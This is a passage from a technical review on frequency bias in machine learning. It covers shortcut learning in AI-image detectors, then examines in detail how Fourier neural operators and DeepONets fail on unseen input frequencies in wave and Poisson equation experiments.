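The two experiments also measured different things. Şirin and colleagues found that removing high frequencies had little effect on most of their tasks, but they tested only the removal of low frequencies on new generators. Liu and colleagues removed only high frequencies. Both results could be right if detectors learn generator-specific cues at both ends of the spectrum. A study could test this by training the same detectors on the same images, removing each end in turn, and measuring accuracy on real images and on fakes from an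 unseen generator.

Most detector research still assumes that both the evidence and the shortcuts lie in high frequencies. *Frequency-Aware Semantic Fusion with Gated Injection for AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) discards the lowest band of each image to avoid low-frequency shortcuts, and hides random patches of the higher bands during training to discourage the detector from depending on a few generator-specific patterns.

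### Predicting which band will do harm

These cases rule out any frequency account in which one end of the spectrum is always safer to use. A stronger bias towards low frequencies would probably have helped the face detectors of Liu and colleagues and harmed the ground classifiers of Şirin and colleagues. For shortcuts, the harmful band depends on which frequencies predict the label in the training data and whether they still do after the shift. Neither a heat map nor a filter test of the model can show whether those frequencies remain predictive.

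This makes the account more accurate but harder to test. After a model fails, researchers can often find a band that stopped predicting the label and blame the failure on it. The account makes a prediction only if they identify the band beforehand. The ImageNet search comes closest to this, because Wang and colleagues identified shortcut classes from ordinary photographs and then found that those classes did worse on renditions. In a similar test of Şirin and colleagues' work, researchers would choose how many diagonals to remove using only the training settings of NICO++, and then measure accuracy in a new setting.

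## Neural operators tested on unseen frequencies

Researchers can name the harmful frequencies in advance if they build the test inputs wave by wave. This is easy with neural operators, networks that map one function to another. One can, for example, take the initial shape of a stretched string and predict its shape a moment later. The string obeys a partial differential equation (PDE), which relates rates of change in space and time. A conventional solver solves the equation from scratch for every initial shape, while a neural operator learns from many solved cases and then handles new ones quickly. In *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations*, Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020) report that their neural operator took 0.005 seconds on a fluid-flow problem, while a solver took 2.2 seconds.

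Spatial frequency here is how quickly the string's height varies along its length. An experimenter can write the initial shape as a sum of sine waves,

u₀(x) = Σ aₖ sin(kπx), with k from 1 to K,

and then train on shapes with a small K and test on shapes with a larger one. The experimenter knows exactly which frequencies are new, and the solver supplies the correct answer for every test shape.

### The Fourier neural operator and DeepONet

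The Fourier neural operator (FNO) of Li and colleagues first turns the input at each point x into a longer list of numbers, v(x), often 32 or 64 of them. It then applies about four Fourier layers and converts the result back into a single function. Each layer has five steps:

1. Take the Fourier transform of v.
2. Keep the lowest frequencies, called the retained modes, and set the rest to zero.
3. Multiply the coefficients at each retained frequency k by a learned matrix R(k).
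4. Transform back.
5. Add Wv(x), a learned linear map that acts on each point separately, and apply an activation function σ.

In symbols, the new value is

σ( Wv(x) + F⁻¹[R(k) · Fv(k)](x) ),

where F is the Fourier transform. Li and colleagues retained 16 modes in one dimension and 12 per direction in two. *SirenFNO* (2026) gives the usual reasons for the cutoff, which are that low frequencies tend to be the largest in PDE problems and that fewer modes mean fewer weights.

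An FNO can output frequencies above its cutoff because the pointwise path W passes every frequency and the activation functions create new ones. In a fluid-flow example from Li and colleagues, keeping only the first 20 modes of the true solution gives an error of about 2 per cent, but an FNO with 12 retained modes predicted the flow to within 1 per cent.

DeepONet, the other common design, has two sub-networks. The trunk network takes a position x and outputs N learned functions tₖ(x). The branch network takes samples of the input function and outputs a coefficient for each of them. The prediction is

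û(x) = Σ bₖ(u₀) tₖ(x).

DeepONet has no Fourier cutoff, but all its outputs are mixtures of the same N functions, and it can also favour some frequencies. In *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts*, Heinlein and Taraz (2026) found that most of the error came from the branch network once N was large enough. For two equations, the branch network learned the coefficients of the dominant, low-frequency patterns better than those of the other patterns.

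### A wave outside the retained modes

Waves on a closed ring of length 1 that start at rest and travel at constant speed c give a simple example of what can go wrong above the cutoff. At time T, the height of a wave with k cycles around the ring is its starting height times cos(2πkcT). If cT = 1/8, this factor is 0.71 for one cycle, 0 for two, −1 for four, 1 for eight and −1 for twelve.

Suppose an FNO has one layer, a single channel and no activation function, and that both its retained modes and the training waves stop at four cycles. The layer multiplies each retained wave by R(k) + w, where w is the weight of the pointwise path. It can fit the training data perfectly with any value of w, because R(k) can compensate. Above four cycles, the layer multiplies waves by w alone.

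Suppose the test input is cos(2πx) + 0.5 cos(16πx), which has 20 per cent of its energy in the eight-cycle wave. The correct output is 0.71 cos(2πx) + 0.5 cos(16πx), and the layer returns 0.71 cos(2πx) + 0.5w cos(16πx). With w = 0 the eight-cycle wave disappears, and the relative error (the size of the error divided by the size of the correct output) is 0.58. With w = −1 the eight-cycle wave comes out upside down and the relative error is 1.15, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere. Setting w to 1 would give the correct output for eight cycles but not for twelve.

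Raising the cutoff to twelve cycles gives the fast waves their own weights, but the training data contain no such waves, so those weights keep their random starting values. In a full FNO, the activation functions produce some high frequencies inside the network, so training does adjust the high-frequency weights, but it fits them to by-products of low-frequency inputs.

If the wave speed varies along the string, the equation also moves energy from one frequency to another. R(k) treats each frequency separately, so an FNO has to learn this exchange through its activation functions. *KANO* (2025) shows that the exchange an FNO layer produces depends on its input, and argues that this makes the network fragile on inputs from a different distribution.

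### The wave equation with higher frequencies

Xie and Luo (2026), in *Frequency Bias and OOD Generalization in Neural Operators*, compared an FNO and a DeepONet on a string whose wave speed c(x) varies along its length:

∂²u/∂t² = ∂/∂x ( c(x)² ∂u/∂x ).

The string is fixed at both ends and starts at rest. The networks received the initial shape and the wave speed at 128 points, and predicted the shape at a fixed later time. Training shapes contained sine waves up to a limit K_train, and the frequency test added waves above it. Xie and Luo do not give K_train or say how far above it the added waves were. A second test changed how smoothly the wave speed varied.

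They also varied the number of retained modes in the FNO. The table gives its mean relative errors.

| Retained modes | In distribution | Higher frequencies | Changed smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.207 | 1.298 | 0.059 |
| 16 | 0.199 | 1.356 | 0.059 |
| 32 | 0.239 | 1.467 | 0.060 |

Retaining more modes did not reduce the error on unseen frequencies, which rose by 13 per cent between 8 and 32 modes. Xie and Luo list only one random seed, so the rise may not be reliable.

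All three errors in the middle column are above 1. An FNO that predicted the familiar waves correctly and left out the new ones would have an error below 1, at least when the frequencies do not interact. These networks must therefore have added spurious waves or predicted the familiar ones incorrectly. The error spectra fit this, since the FNO's errors rose over a range of middle and high frequencies rather than only at the highest ones. Some of that spread may come from the equation, because its varying wave speed turns one input frequency into several output frequencies.

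Xie and Luo report DeepONet's errors only in graphs. DeepONet was less accurate than the FNO on familiar frequencies, but its error grew less under the frequency shift and was spread more evenly over the spectrum. Its predictions kept the peaks and troughs in roughly the right positions. Xie and Luo suggest that DeepONet degrades more gradually because it has no hard cutoff. But raising the FNO's cutoff did not help, which suggests that the cutoff was not its main problem.

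A smaller rise in error from a worse starting point is also weak evidence of robustness, and two networks are too few to fit the trend line needed to measure effective robustness. The smoothness test provides little evidence of robustness because it was evidently easier than the in-distribution test, with errors less than a third as large.

### Missing data and architecture

Xie and Luo conclude that the FNO's architecture, rather than its capacity, explains the failure. Missing training data could also explain much of it. In the ring example, every value of w fits the training waves, so the data don't determine which value is right.

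*Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?* (Subedi and Tewari, 2026) proves that even if a network learns a map perfectly at the points of a coarse grid, no method can guarantee accuracy between those points without some assumption about smoothness, even with unlimited examples. The theorem does not cover unseen input frequencies, but similar reasoning applies to them. Many maps agree on all the training examples and differ elsewhere, and the architecture only determines which of these maps the network learns.

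Experiments on other equations support the role of training data. Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025), in *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, trained FNOs on Darcy flow, a model of fluid seeping through porous ground. They kept the grid at a resolution of 128 and removed frequencies above 8, 16, 32 or 64 from the data. Errors grew, mostly at high frequencies, as the training and test limits moved apart. The networks also added high-frequency energy to predictions that should have had none. Two other equations gave the same pattern. The researchers seem to have filtered the solutions as well as the inputs, so the correct answers changed too, which makes this a less clean test than adding waves to a string.

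Sakarvadia and colleagues substantially improved accuracy across resolutions by adding a small amount of high-resolution data to the training set. But the FNOs also failed when the researchers kept the frequencies fixed and changed only how finely the grid sampled them, so frequency content was not the only problem.

An FNO can have difficulty using extra modes even without a shift. Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Fourier Neural Operators from a Spectral Perspective*, found that 1.2 per cent of the Fourier components in one fluid-flow dataset held 99 per cent of the energy. Training therefore rewards an FNO mainly for getting those few right. The favoured frequencies need not be the lowest. In a chemical reaction model whose energy peaked between modes 5 and 10, the FNO's advantage over a convolutional network was largest in that range. When Qin and colleagues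 trained further FNOs on the errors of the first, the combination could use many more modes, and its error on Darcy flow fell from 0.0067 to 0.0036. The extra modes helped once training rewarded the network for learning them, though only for frequencies present in the data.

Researchers could test the role of missing data directly by adding high-frequency shapes to the training data of both networks in the wave study. If the FNO then did as well as DeepONet on those frequencies, missing data would account for most of its original failure there. Testing both networks above the new frequency limit would show whether the architectures still differ in how they extrapolate.

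The result of the comparison may also depend on the equation. Shikhman (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families*, trained 750 models, with 50 seeds for each of three architectures on each of five equations. The FNO had the lowest in-distribution error on all five, but the robustness ranking changed with the equation and the kind of shift. On the nonlinear Schrödinger equation, which also describes waves, changing the resolution barely affected the FNO or the DeepONet-style model. On the Poisson equation, the FNO was the least robust of the three to changes in resolution and to small disturbances of the input.

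### Error inside and outside the training band

In *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, Dong and Cheng (2026) studied the Poisson equation, Δu = f, which is simple enough to give an exact formula for the error. Here Δ is the positive version of the Laplace operator, f is a forcing, such as a distribution of electric charge, and u is the response. On a square with periodic edges, each wave in f produces the same wave in u, divided by a number λ that grows with the square of the frequency.

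Their model is neither an FNO nor a DeepONet. It learns one curve, h(λ), and multiplies each wave in the forcing by it, so a perfect model would have h(λ) = 1/λ. Dong and Cheng measure the error by its gradient, which gives

‖∇(u − û)‖² = Σ λᵢ (1/λᵢ − h(λᵢ))² |fᵢ|²,

where fᵢ is the strength of wave i in the forcing. This has the same form as the variance formula for a linear classifier, but it does not require the frequencies to be uncorrelated. It holds for every single input, because the error is a whole function and its waves do not overlap in the sum.

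The training forcings contained waves up to 12 cycles. The in-band error is the part of the sum from frequencies within this band, and the out-of-band error is the rest. Dong and Cheng predict the in-band error by multiplying the size of the in-band forcing by ε_eff, an average model error that weights each frequency by its power in the forcing. They predict the out-of-band error using the out-of-band magnitude, the size of the part of the forcing above 12 cycles.

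They ran four experiments:

| | Test forcings | Correlations with the error |
|---|---|---|
| A | Same band as in training | 0.980 with the size of the forcing |
| B | Waves up to 28 cycles added | 0.940 with out-of-band magnitude, 0.314 with in-band magnitude |
| C | In-band only, spread evenly or concentrated at the low or high end | 1.000 with the in-band predictor |
| D | Even, low and high versions, each with and without out-of-band waves | With out-of-band waves added to the even version, 0.976 with out-of-band magnitude and −0.06 with average in-band frequency |

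The perfect correlation in experiment C follows from the definitions. Squaring ε_eff and multiplying by the in-band energy gives the in-band part of the error formula, which is the whole error for these forcings. Dong and Cheng present the predictor as computable without the true solution, but calculating it requires 1/λ, which is enough to solve the equation exactly. No such formula is available for most problems people would give to a neural operator.

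Out-of-band magnitude is not equal to the error, but it has an advantage that has little to do with frequency, which is that it grows with the size of the forcing. So does the error, because the model is linear, and the random forcings varied considerably in size. In experiment A, size alone gave a correlation of 0.98. Average frequency stays the same when a forcing doubles, so it would correlate weakly with the absolute error even if it strongly affected the error relative to the forcing. The contrast between 0.98 and almost zero in experiment D is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison would be fairer if each error were divided by the size of its forcing before the correlations were computed.

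The averages in experiment C allow a rough version of this. Per unit of forcing, the error was 0.069 with the energy at the low end of the band and 0.194 with it at the high end, so the model's accuracy depended on frequency even within its training band. Experiment B also offers some evidence that size alone does not explain the error, since in-band magnitude also measures size and its correlation with the error was only 0.314.

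The out-of-band waves did little damage on average. In experiment D, they raised the mean error by 8 per cent for the even forcings, 3 per cent for the low ones and 66 per cent for the high ones, though the error for the high ones was much smaller to begin with. The Poisson equation probably explains much of this. In the gradient measure, the correct response to a wave is inversely proportional to its frequency, so ignoring a wave of 28 cycles adds only 1/28 as much error as ignoring an equally strong wave of one cycle. Waves on a string do not shrink with frequency in this way, and in that problem the unseen frequencies ruined the FNO's predictions. The harm from an unseen frequency depends on the equation as well as the model.

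### Differences from image classification

The wave study clearly supports the frequency account, because adding new frequencies to the input was enough to make an accurate model fail. But Xie and Luo created the shift by adding frequencies, so their experiment cannot show how often frequency causes the failure when a shift arises in some other way. Both 2026 studies also used simulated systems without measurement noise. Recordings from a real string or fluid would differ from the training data in other ways as well as in frequency, much as photographs from a new camera do.

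Image classification lacks several features that make these experiments easy to interpret. The equation determines the correct output even for waves that no training example contained, whereas no formula gives the correct label of a photograph from its spectrum. A neural operator outputs a function, so researchers can see at which frequencies it is wrong, but a classifier outputs a label, which has no spatial frequencies. In the Poisson problem, each frequency in the input affects only the same frequency in the output, while what a photograph shows depends on how waves of many frequencies line up.

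An image classifier can become more robust by becoming less sensitive to high frequencies, because fine noise on a photograph of a dog does not change the right answer. But a neural operator that leaves out a fast wave on a string gets the answer wrong, because the wave is part of the problem to be solved. For a neural operator, lower sensitivity to unfamiliar frequencies can at best reduce the error, as in the ring example, where dropping the eight-cycle wave causes a smaller error than inverting it.
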